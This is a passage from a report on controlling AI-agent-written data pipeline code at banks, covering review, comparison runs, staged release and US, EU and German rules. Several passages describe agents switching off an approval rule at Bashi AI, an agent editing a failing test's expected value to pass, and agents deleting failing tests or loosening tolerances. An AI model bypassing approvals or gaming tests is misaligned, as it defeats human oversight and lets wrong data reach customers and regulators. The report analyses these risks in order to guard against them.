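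A rejection was more informative than an acceptance. Across all settings, including medium effort, 205 of the models' 232 rejections were of wrong patches. The models rejected correct patches in about 9% of the reviews of such patches. By the researchers' count, roughly one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches and 91% of correct ones would reduce the share of wrong patches from about 17% to 9% among those it accepts. That reduction is well worth the measured average of about nine US cents per Opus review, but other checks would still need to catch many wrong patches. The lead researcher works for a company that makes an AI review tool, which if anything makes the unflattering result more credible.

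Business rules are harder for a model to check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports on model reviews of small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Without a specification, the share of reviews that caught the bug ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the business rule was. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between known points. In one experiment, all five reviews of it raised doubts about whether the data was in order, missed the wrong method, and passed the function as correct. The percentages are weak evidence because there were so few functions, but a reviewer who doesn't know the rule can miss the fault every time, and in that case repeating the review won't help.

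People and models also tend to comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked about its purpose and its tests. The projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones, though some of the rejected AI suggestions may have been correct but unnecessary. A greater concern for a bank is that when an AI tool reviewed agent-written code, it was reviewing its own work in 94% of cases. Even separate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a bank should at least use a different model for review and give it the original request and facts about the real tables.

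### The dispute over human approval

Some bankers fear that reviewers will stop paying attention as agents improve. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey that asked 230 US bank professionals about the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards. The most common answer, from 34%, was that reviewers defer to the software instead of using their own judgement. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that the risk is greater when the software is usually right, because people lose focus when there is rarely anything to find.

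SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, describes six experiments with more than 1,300 participants that point to a different cause of complacency. The main cause was a lack of accountability for monitoring the AI, and people accepted its output more readily when they knew nobody would check their work. A bank can act on this by rechecking a sample of approvals and telling reviewers that it does so.

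A bank can also plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, as a consultant suggests in the American Banker article. For example, a team could remove the step that drops duplicate addresses from an otherwise good script and submit it for review, with a separate control to block its release. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their true catch rate runs from 39% to 78%. This estimate is imprecise, but few banks have any estimate of their reviewers' catch rate.

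Thorough review also takes time. In Hall's hypothetical example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then needs 11 hours to verify them. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes to remove this bottleneck by letting agents sign off on most changes, except where a named person must bear legal accountability.

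Officials also have doubts about relying on human checks. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, questioned whether having a person check an AI system's individual outputs is an adequate safeguard. They suggested that it matters more for banks to retain overall accountability. Banks and insurers had raised a related concern at meetings in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do (Bank of England, 2026).

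One reason to keep human approval is expertise. ABA Banking Journal (2025) argues that expert review must involve a person at some point, and that another AI agent is no substitute. It bases this on automated lending, where a person steps in above certain thresholds and checks samples of the rest. Another reason is that a bank has to account for its decisions afterwards. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), an official of the European Banking Authority says human bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how the bank uses AI.

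None of these studies had people and models review the same faulty code, so they can't establish whether people or models miss more faults. But the results for models are too weak to support agent sign-off for code that affects credit or supervisory reports. A bank might reasonably accept agent sign-off for a marketing feature if the other checks are strong. When a person approves the code, they should mainly decide whether the request is right and whether the evidence is good enough. A comparison run can find a doubled total in minutes, which neither a person nor a model can reliably do by reading the code.

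### Running old and new code together

Suppose the bank already has a spending job, written years ago in SQL, and an agent rewrites it in PySpark. The old job keeps only each customer's newest address before it joins the tables, but the agent's version leaves out that step. In a comparison run, both versions process the same purchases and the same customer table:

| Customer | Old total | New total | Difference |
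|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 400 | +100 |

Row counts take the least work to compare. Both outputs have three rows, so this check passes. Row counts are good for finding lost customers or a load that ran twice, but here the sum has already combined A's extra rows into one.

A control total is the sum of a whole column, which should be the same in both outputs. Here it is 300 in one and 400 in the other, which shows an error but not which customer is affected. A control total also misses errors that cancel out, such as moving 50 from C to B.

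The most informative comparison matches the two outputs customer by customer and lists every difference:

```python
both = (old.withColumnRenamed("card_spend", "old_spend")
    .join(new.withColumnRenamed("card_spend", "new_spend"),
          "customer_id", "full_outer"))
changed = both.filter(
    ~F.col("old_spend").eqNullSafe(F.col("new_spend")))
```

The result is a single row showing 100 and 200 for customer A. The `full_outer` option keeps customers who appear in only one output. `eqNullSafe` counts a missing value as different from a number, whereas an ordinary "not equal" filter would silently drop those rows. Before running this, the bank should confirm that each output lists no customer more than once. Otherwise the comparison can multiply rows, as the faulty job did.

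Both versions must read the same frozen copy of the data. If the old job runs at midnight and the new one at two in the morning, late purchases and changed addresses will produce differences unrelated to the code. The run should also cover more than one day and include the end of a month, a day with many refunds and a restart after a failure, because jobs tend to go wrong at these times.

### Tolerances and expected differences

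The outputs of two correct programs can differ slightly because of rounding, so teams set a tolerance, the largest difference they will ignore. A tolerance that looks strict on a grand total can hide large errors for individual customers. If the bank's customers spend 50 million a day, a tolerance of 0.1% allows a difference of 50,000, so 500 customers' totals could each be 100 too high without the comparison flagging a problem.

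Setting the tolerance for each customer is safer. Card amounts have a fixed number of decimals, so with an exact number type the two totals should agree to the cent and the tolerance can be zero. If rounding is unavoidable, a limit of one cent per customer would still expose A. Rounding errors should usually go both ways, so thousands of small differences in the same direction suggest a fault.

A comparison run over a million customers might produce 10,000 differences, too many to examine one by one. Grouping them by number of addresses would show that every affected customer has more than one, and a single correction would then remove all the differences. An agent could search for such patterns quickly, but someone should confirm the explanation on a few real cases. The agent shouldn't be able to raise the tolerance or mark a difference as acceptable, because it could then easily finish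 the task without resolving the differences.

Some differences are intended. If the new version subtracts refunds, customer A's total should fall from 100 to 40 when A returns the item that cost 60. Before the run, the team can predict in writing that only the totals of customers with refunds will change, and that each will fall by exactly the amount refunded. Any other difference then needs an explanation. Without a prediction, people can too easily assume that every difference was intended.

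### When the old output is missing or wrong

A new feature has no old output to compare with, but the bank can compare the feature's sum with a figure from another system, such as the day's total in the card ledger, after removing purchases by former customers. It can also ask someone to calculate the feature by hand for a few dozen customers, including some with two addresses. Having another agent write a second program takes less work, but that program may contain the same mistake.

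A comparison run shows only whether the new code agrees with the old code, which may itself be wrong. If the old job also doubles A's spending, a new job with the same fault matches it perfectly. A correct new job produces 100 where the old one produces 200, and an agent told to remove all differences may put the fault back. If Commonwealth Bank had rewritten its reporting program while code 5000 was missing from it and compared the two sets of reports, a new version with the same omission would have passed.

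Correcting an old error can also disrupt models that were trained on it. A lending model trained on doubled totals may score customers with two addresses differently once the totals are right, although their spending hasn't changed. The team should therefore tell everyone who uses the column before it publishes the correction, and the credit team may need to retrain its model first.

### Test data without the troublesome rows

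Comparison runs are most revealing on real data, but banks restrict who may see it and may not want an agent to read customers' purchases. Many teams instead use masked data, in which a program has replaced names, card numbers and other identifying details with invented ones. If that program gives every row of the customer table a new customer number, customer A's two entries look like two different customers and the duplicate can't be detected. The program has to use the same substitute for A in every row and table where A appears.

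Taking a small sample can also remove duplicates. Suppose 10,000 customers each have two rows in the customer table, one for each address. If the team keeps a random 1% of the rows, each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping both, so the sample will contain both rows for only about one customer. If the team instead picks 1% of the customer numbers and keeps every row for those customers, the sample will contain both rows for about 100.

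Synthetic data, which JPMorgan's researchers used in their experiment, consists of invented rows that resemble the real ones. A synthetic table can closely match the real averages and still list each customer only once. The team can add awkward cases by hand, such as a second address, a purchase in yen or a missing amount, but it can't add cases it doesn't know about.

A good compromise is to run both versions on the real data in a restricted environment and give the agent only summaries of the results. A summary could show that 10,000 totals differ, all for customers with more than one address, without revealing what any customer bought. Figures for small groups may still identify someone, so the summaries should leave them out.

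### Nubank's migration

Comparison runs are best suited to replacing old code with new code that should do the same job. Nubank, a digital bank that began in Brazil, replaced code in this way to split its main data pipeline into smaller modules. The pipeline had grown over eight years to more than six million lines of code. According to Devin's *How Nubank refactors millions of lines of code to improve engineering efficiency*, a promotional page for the coding agent, the plan was for more than 1,000 engineers to move about 100,000 pieces of code over 18 months.

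Nubank began moving the code by hand in 2023 and later gave much of the work to Devin, an AI coding agent. Its team collected examples of code that engineers had already moved, and used some to train the agent and the rest to test its progress. The training reportedly doubled Devin's completion score and cut the time per task from about 40 minutes to 10. Devin also wrote small tools for repetitive steps, such as working out which country a file belonged to from its location. Engineers reviewed the changes, made minor adjustments and merged them.

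Only the vendor reports the results, although it quotes a Nubank product manager who praises the work. The vendor claims the migration needed 8 to 12 times fewer engineering hours and cost over 20 times less. The first figure compares the usual hours for a task with the hours spent prompting Devin and reviewing its work. The second compares the cost of running Devin with an engineer's pay, and appears to leave out the reviewers' time. These savings are plausible for repetitive work with many past examples, but they don't show that the new pipeline produces the same data as the old one.

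The page mentions that business units "verified" their migrations but does not describe how, and it reports neither an error rate nor a comparison of old and new outputs. Nubank may well have compared them, but it would have had to plan the comparison carefully because some of its datasets depended on others in chains of up to 70 steps. If a bank compares only complete runs of such a chain, a mistake in the first step can appear in every later output. Giving each new program the old pipeline's data as input avoids this, because any difference must then come from that program. The bank still needs to run the whole new chain afterwards to find faults that arise only when the new programs work together.

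### Release in stages

Even a good comparison run covers only past data, so a bank can begin the release with a shadow run. The new job processes each day's real purchases but writes to a table that no other program uses, while the old job continues to supply the real output. After a few weeks without unexplained differences between the two outputs, the bank can let a small group of users or customers depend on the new table.

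For the spending total, it makes sense to begin with marketing, where errors do less harm, and leave the lending model until later. The bank can also begin with 1% of customers. If 1,000 customers with two addresses shop every day, the bank would then use about ten wrong totals a day from the faulty job, instead of 1,000. The customers should be a random sample, because a pilot among the bank's own employees might include few people with foreign purchases or complicated records.

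A small first stage limits the damage from a silent error but doesn't by itself reveal it. A customer is unlikely to complain about a slightly odd offer, so two weeks without complaints are weak evidence that the totals are right. Somebody has to check the totals during each stage, and the team should decide beforehand what result would stop the release.

### Rollback and live monitoring

If something goes wrong, the bank can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. For a data pipeline, a rollback has to include the data as well as the code. Restoring the old script stops new errors, but yesterday's table still contains 200 for customer A. The bank must also restore the configuration file, or the old script may run with the new settings.

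The simplest arrangement is to keep each day's output as a separate version and have other programs read whichever version the bank has marked as current. The bank can then switch back to an earlier version in seconds. Switching back doesn't correct copies that other teams have already made, or decisions based on those copies. Similarly, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within an hour and a half in July 2024, but many of the computers that had already crashed needed repair by hand.

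Changes to a table's structure need more planning. If the new job renames `card_spend` and other teams update their programs to match, going back to the old job will break those programs. The new job can instead write the column under both names until nobody reads the old one, then drop it. A team should also practise the rollback before release, because an untested procedure may fail when it is urgently needed.

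After release, the job can run some of the same checks each day before it publishes its table. For the spending job, the most useful check compares the sum of the output with the total purchases made by current customers. Comparing today's total with yesterday's is much weaker, because doubling the spending of 1% of customers raises the total by only about 1%, and a busy Saturday can easily change it by more.

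Inputs need checks as well, because a job can be correct at release and go wrong later without any change to its code. The customer table may have one row per person until another team starts keeping old addresses as extra rows. A daily count of duplicate customer numbers would catch this on the first day. When a check fails, the job can leave yesterday's table in place and alert someone. The right response depends on how the data is used. Yesterday's spending is good enough for choosing offers, but a fraud model may need current data.

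### The outages of November 2026

These steps take time and staff, and a series of outages in November 2026 suggested that large organisations were short of both. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. Over several days, failures also affected Microsoft 365, Apple's payment service, a classified network of the US National Security Agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which halted flights nationwide.

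Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that a rush to fix flaws found by AI models had caused the outages. *The Washington Sun* reported this, relying on three people familiar with the private talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Senator Mark Warner's office also linked badly installed patches to the bank outages and the NSA failure. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later gave a similar explanation in public (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Administration officials said the outages were not connected, which is compatible with many organisations rushing similar work at the same time.

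Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws during testing.

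These accounts show a strain on testing and release capacity. They do not show that AI agents wrote the patches, and it is unclear how far people or AI tools were responsible for approving them. The failures were also not silent data errors, since customers noticed them at once. But agent-written pipeline code may need the same testers and release slots as urgent security fixes. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, had warned in July that payment code can now change faster than anyone can check its reliability. A bank under such pressure can postpone a new marketing feature and lose only a few offers, but postponing a security patch may leave its systems open to attack.

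Urgent fixes can also weaken the controls. During a security clean-up at Bashi AI in autumn 2026, agents ran scripts that switched off the approval rule before individual changes and restored it afterwards. Manji counts 16 changes that entered protected code this way without prior approval, under a recorded emergency procedure. The merge script was then the only remaining check, and it wrongly recorded four changes as having passed their tests because it read a summary status instead of the required test's result. The company corrected the script to read that result directly and turned the approval rule back on.

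## What bank supervisors require of a code change

Unlike a start-up, a bank that switches off its approval rule for an urgent fix may have to justify the decision to its supervisors, the public authorities that inspect banks and can order them to change how they work. Supervisors can ask to see different things depending on where the bank is. US guidance concentrates on models, which leaves out most pipeline code, while the European Union (EU) has binding rules on every change to a bank's software.

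### The US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of losses from decisions that rely on a model's output. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules, unless one of those theories underlies its design or use. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old definition did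 not require complexity or explicitly exclude either of these, and it also covered methods based on "mathematical" theories.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover.

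Applied to the spending job and its surroundings, the guidance gives these results:

| Software | Does the guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that writes the job | No | It is generative and agentic AI |
| The job that totals card spending | No | It adds up numbers by fixed rules |
| Code that calculates a credit score | Yes, as part of the credit model | The score is a statistical estimate |
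| The spending job, once a credit model uses its output | Indirectly | Poor inputs add to the model's risk |

The third row holds even if an agent wrote the code. The exclusion applies to models that are themselves generative or agentic, and a conventional credit model coded by an agent is still neither. The agencies don't discuss this case, but this is the natural reading of their text.

The last row matters most for silent errors. The guidance lists input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, and a critical assessment of data quality among the possible tests. Someone validating the credit model will find the join that doubles customer A's total if they ask where the column `card_spend` comes from, but not if they take the column as given. The guidance recommends considering extra analysis when a bank uses a *model* for a new purpose, but it has no equivalent recommendation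 for a column that one team built for offers and another team uses for loans.

A model that selects offers probably meets the definition too, since it estimates how a customer will respond. Banks can apply lighter checks to it, because the guidance ties their rigour to a model's purpose and how much depends on its output. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to record it and watch whether its use changes.

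The guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the authority to get things changed. A second language model can criticise a script, but it has no authority in the bank to get the script changed.

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In another footnote, they say they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

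### Other duties of US banks

Federal standards for safety and soundness apply to a bank's software whether or not it counts as a model. They call for internal controls and information systems that suit the bank's size and risks and that provide timely and accurate financial, operational and regulatory reports. A bank that overstates its card lending in an official return because of a faulty join can't excuse the error on the grounds that the job was simple arithmetic. The standards don't specify how to test or review code.

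Supervisors also decide which faults deserve formal attention. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes a revised OCC policy that concentrates on problems with a material effect on safety, soundness or compliance with the law. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank. A pattern of unchecked changes to lending data might be serious enough for formal attention, though a single wrong marketing feature rarely would be.

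Banks listed on a stock exchange must also maintain internal control over financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their managers to assess each year whether these controls work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Auditors usually examine how the company changes its programs, and may ask for the request, test results and approval for each change in a sample. When the controls over program changes work well, an auditor can rely on an automated calculation without testing it in full every year, so a weakness in those controls casts doubt on many calculations at once.

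This duty covers a job that computes interest income for the accounts, but not one that only supplies data for offers. A bank that keeps the code for both in the same repository will probably find it easier to use one approval procedure for everything.

US law requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant the specific main reasons. If doubled spending makes A look overstretched, the reason the bank gives may be false. A could then complain, and the bank might discover the error that way.

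Most banks' agents also run on another company's model. The agencies have guidance on such dependence, and in September 2026 they and the credit union regulator proposed a new version (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### The request for information and the OCC's framework

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in April, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that they would request information from banks and others "in the near future," particularly about banks' use of these technologies. Such a request gathers evidence before the agencies decide whether to write rules. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned.

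In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence". A recent executive order introduced that term for what US law had called artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary systems already in use. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not assess themselves against it. It does cover some of what the April guidance left open, because the OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models.

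The framework suggests classifying a use of AI by its potential consequences, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

By this reasoning, an agent that can only open a pull request is close in risk to the drafting assistant. The same agent with permission to merge and release its code is much riskier, even if the model and code are the same. The code's purpose should also matter, because under the framework examiners are to consider what happens if an agent's output is not fit for purpose. The OCC's example activities, which range from credit decisions to customer service, do not include software development, but the list is open-ended.

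Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the controls that examiners might look for. A bank may document an agent's purpose, the data and systems it can use, the actions it can take and when a person has to review its work. The framework distinguishes approving an output before anyone uses it from monitoring by someone who can intervene. Approving a pull request is an example of the first, and a daily check on a running job is closer to the second.

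State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### The EU rules on software changes

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) in general, so it applies whether or not a program counts as a model. The detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is binding law. Article 16 covers developing and testing systems, and Article 17 covers changing them.

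Article 16 first requires a bank's policy to make staff identify the technical specifications and requirements for a system, with particular attention to security and to approval by the business function concerned. For the spending job, the marketing team would approve a description of what the total should include. The bank can decide at this stage whether refunds reduce the total.

The bank then has to test and approve every system before use and again after maintenance. The amount of testing depends on how critical the business process is, and the tests must be designed to verify that the system will "perform as intended". The article sets no minimum number of tests, coverage target or pass rate.

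Article 16 also requires source code reviews "covering both static and dynamic testing". Static testing examines code without running it, and dynamic testing runs it. The bank has to identify and analyse weaknesses and anomalies in the code, adopt a plan to deal with them and monitor the plan. The wording does not require a person to read every line, and much of the work could be automated.

A bank must analyse anomalies even if it uses a pass-rate threshold. The regulation does not forbid accepting code that passes more than 80% of its tests, but a bank that releases the job without finding out why the test with the two-address customer failed will have trouble showing that it analysed the anomaly.

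Article 17 covers "all changes to software", however small. Its list of what a bank's procedures must contain includes:

- a record of the purpose, scope and timeline of the change and its expected outcomes
- controlled testing and effective quality assurance
- independence between those who approve a change and those who request or carry it out
- fall-back procedures, with someone responsible for aborting or reversing a failed change
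- safeguards for emergency changes, which the bank must document and assess again afterwards

EU rules let a bank shorten its procedure for a code change in an emergency, but the bank has to revisit the change later. This would have applied to many of the rushed security patches of November 2026 if the banks had been in the EU.

If a team writes down what it expects a comparison run to show, for example that only the totals of customers with refunds will change, that prediction can serve as part of the record of expected outcomes.

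### Who may approve an agent's change

Separation of duties means that no one can both make a change and approve it. The European Commission's text applies this to functions within the bank. In the spending example, marketing requests the change, and a developer uses an agent to make it. The agent is the developer's tool, so the developer's approval would not be independent, even if the agent wrote the whole script.

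Marketing can't supply the independent approval either, because it requested the change. It approves the specification, which is a form of validation. A separate function has to approve the release, and that approval mainly concerns verification. A strict supervisor might consider a colleague from the developer's own team part of the same function as the developer.

The regulation does not specify whether an approver must be human. A bank would find it hard to present an agent as independent if the development team set it up and can edit its prompt. However well human approvers perform, the bank can at least check their independence from the development team, because it knows which department employs them.

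Accounts matter for the same reason. Article 20 requires procedures that uniquely identify people and systems. The European Commission allows shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the bank can still establish who is accountable. If an EU bank let an agent approve changes through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI, it would struggle to prove that its approvals were independent.

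### Real data in tests

Article 16 allows only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data in development and test environments. Masked data that uses the same substitute for a given customer throughout would count as pseudonymised, so a bank can still test on data that contains duplicates.

As an exception, a bank may store real data in a test environment for a specific occasion and a limited time, if the relevant function approves and the bank reports the occasion to the staff who manage ICT risk. A bank could use this exception for a comparison run on last month's real purchases.

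Whether a shadow run counts as testing in production is less clear, because the new job runs on live systems but its output goes unused. The regulation's introductory text allows testing in production only in exceptional circumstances, with a justification and an approval. Getting the approval takes little effort and avoids a dispute over whether the shadow run is a test or a stage of the release.

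These rules also cover programs written outside the technology department, in proportion to their risk. If a marketing analyst uses an AI agent to write the spending job, the bank still has to test it and control changes to it.

### BaFin on machine-written code

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, is one of the few to have addressed AI-assisted coding directly. On 18 December 2025 it published *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, a guide to the technology risks of AI in financial firms. A short paragraph on coding assistants states that, in principle, the same rules apply to all code, whether people or machines write it.

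BaFin warns that machine-written code may call AI functions the user doesn't know about. Suppose an agent has to split card spending by type of shop, but the data doesn't include shop type. The agent might add a call to an online language model that predicts the type from the shop's name. The code would run and the results would look sensible, but the same purchase could get a different label from one day to the next, and the bank would be sending customer data to an outside company. Static analysis can find the call before release. BaFin adds that a deeper check of the code's quality and comprehensibility can provide further assurance, and it recommends adequate documentation for the later tests.

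The guide also notes that coding assistants let business departments build complex applications themselves. BaFin expects these departments to need the same knowledge and skills as other developers, including for testing.

BaFin calls the guide non-mandatory help. It defines no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) goes further, concluding that firms "must" embed AI systems fully in their existing governance and testing. Any obligation comes from DORA and the delegated regulation, which would apply to the spending job even if BaFin had not published the guide.

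### Risk data, and rules elsewhere

The rules so far mostly concern how a bank changes its software, but another set covers the numbers the software produces. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank supervisors, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known by their document number, BCBS 239. The committee wrote them for the world's most important banks and suggested that national supervisors extend them to other large ones.

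The principles call for risk data that is accurate, reliable, aggregated largely automatically, and reconciled with the bank's other sources, including its accounts where appropriate. For a job that adds up card debts, reconciliation means comparing its total with the ledger, which would expose any double counting. They also call for banks to document their data so that people across the bank use the same definitions.

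BCBS 239 covers data for measuring and reporting risk, so it wouldn't apply to a spending total for offers. It also depends on national supervisors for enforcement. In a 2023 review, ten years after publishing it, the Basel Committee judged only two of 31 major banks fully compliant.

The UK's supervisor differs from the US agencies on which methods model risk guidance should cover. Under its principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, it asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts to complex rule-based methods that are not models but materially affect business decisions. A four-line job that adds up purchases is hardly complex, but a long chain of such jobs that determines who may apply for a loan could qualify. Singapore's technology risk guidelines address code more directly, covering source code review and the separation of duties when a bank moves code to its live systems.

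### Evidence for one agent-written change

An EU bank could keep the following file for the spending job. The last column distinguishes what the delegated regulation requires from what only seems sensible given how agents work.

| Evidence | Entry for the spending job | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Each purchase counts once; refunds don't reduce the total; approved by marketing | Required, Article 16(1) |
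| Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes | New daily column for offers, with no change to existing tables | Required, Article 17(1)(d) |
| Model, prompt and settings | The agent's exact model version, its instructions and the files it received | Inferred |
| Tests of the final version | Ten tests, with the source of each expected total | Testing required, Article 16(2); this level of detail inferred |
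| Discarded and rewritten tests | One test expected 100 and got 200; what happened to it and why | Inferred |
| Code analysis | Warnings, and what the team did about them | Required, Article 16(3) |
| Facts about the real data | Number of rows and of distinct customers in the customer table | Inferred |
| Comparison with other figures | Grand total against the card ledger | Inferred |
| Reviewer | Who examined the change, what they looked at and which version | Inferred |
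| Approval | A function that neither requested nor made the change | Independence required, Article 17(1)(b); link to an exact version inferred |
| Rollback plan | Who can restore the old code, settings and tables, and how | Fall-back procedure required, Article 17(1)(e); including the data inferred |

No US banking rule requires this file for a marketing feature. For a job that feeds the published accounts, an auditor would probably ask for the specification, the test results and the approval. For a credit model, a bank that follows the April guidance would want much of the rest of the file.

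The discarded tests may be the most revealing of the inferred items. They let a reader see that the agent once expected a total of 100, got 200 and changed the expected total to match, while the file without them shows only ten passing tests. Keeping them takes almost no effort because the workflow already has every version, and a reviewer only has to look at the tests whose expected values changed.

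If a bank records which model version wrote each script and later finds that one model tends to mishandle duplicate customers, it can search for everything else that model wrote. The bank can't count on rerunning the agent to see how it arrived at a script, since providers retire models and the same prompt can produce different code each time. BaFin recommends logging model versions for AI systems according to how critical they are, and it warns that outside providers may change a model without notice.

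The bank also has to decide how long to keep the file, because Article 12 of the delegated regulation requires logs of change management and protection against tampering but doesn't set a retention period. Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code went undiscovered for 1,009 days. If Commonwealth Bank had deleted its change records after a year, it might have been unable to work out who added the new code and what they had checked.

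Much of this file can come from the tools that developers already use, and the regulation's introductory text allows banks to rely on existing documents. The agent could also assemble the file, but the entries on approval and test results should come from the systems that recorded them, because an agent that misinterpreted a test could also describe it incorrectly.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

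Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that recent federal guidance did not set rules for AI, but argues that US examiners can already use some of their tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* similarly argues that the exclusion in the April footnote left other regulations on what banks do with AI output unchanged, and that auditors will still follow the data wherever it goes. Before the guidance changed, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, also preferred adjustments to existing policy over a comprehensive overhaul.

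American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about AI agents.

The April exclusion changed less for pipeline code than this objection suggests, because few banks would have validated a sum of purchases as a model even under the broader 2011 definition. The exclusion matters more for the agent itself. Under the old guidance, a bank could have listed the agent in its model inventory, validated it before first use and monitored it regularly. Now no US rule requires a bank to retest its coding agent when the bank changes the underlying model, though that change can alter the quality of every script the agent writes. An examiner following the OCC's framework may ask about the change, but the bank is not required to have an answer ready.

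The EU rules leave a different gap, because the job that writes 200 could come with every document they require even though it is wrong. The documents would show that marketing approved a correct specification, the tests passed on a customer table without duplicates, the code analysis found nothing, an independent function approved the release, and the rollback plan works. A supervisor could make a good argument that the tests were not designed to show that the job performs as intended, but would probably make it only after somebody had found the error.

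More detailed rules might not help much. Tests that never check a total could easily meet a 90% coverage requirement, and a required pass rate of 100% would give agents a reason to delete failing tests. An examiner could learn more by asking where the expected values came from and whether the test data had the same irregularities as the real data. Both questions fit within the EU's existing rules, so EU supervisors mainly need examiners who know to ask them.

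The case for a gap is stronger in the US, where few rules require banks to keep the evidence. Binding duties, such as filing accurate reports and giving truthful reasons for refusing a loan, mostly take effect after an error has done harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. The senator was concerned with cyber risks, but silent errors raise the same problem. Criticism of weak testing is most useful while the damage is still small, which is also when an examiner will find it hardest to show that the weakness is material.
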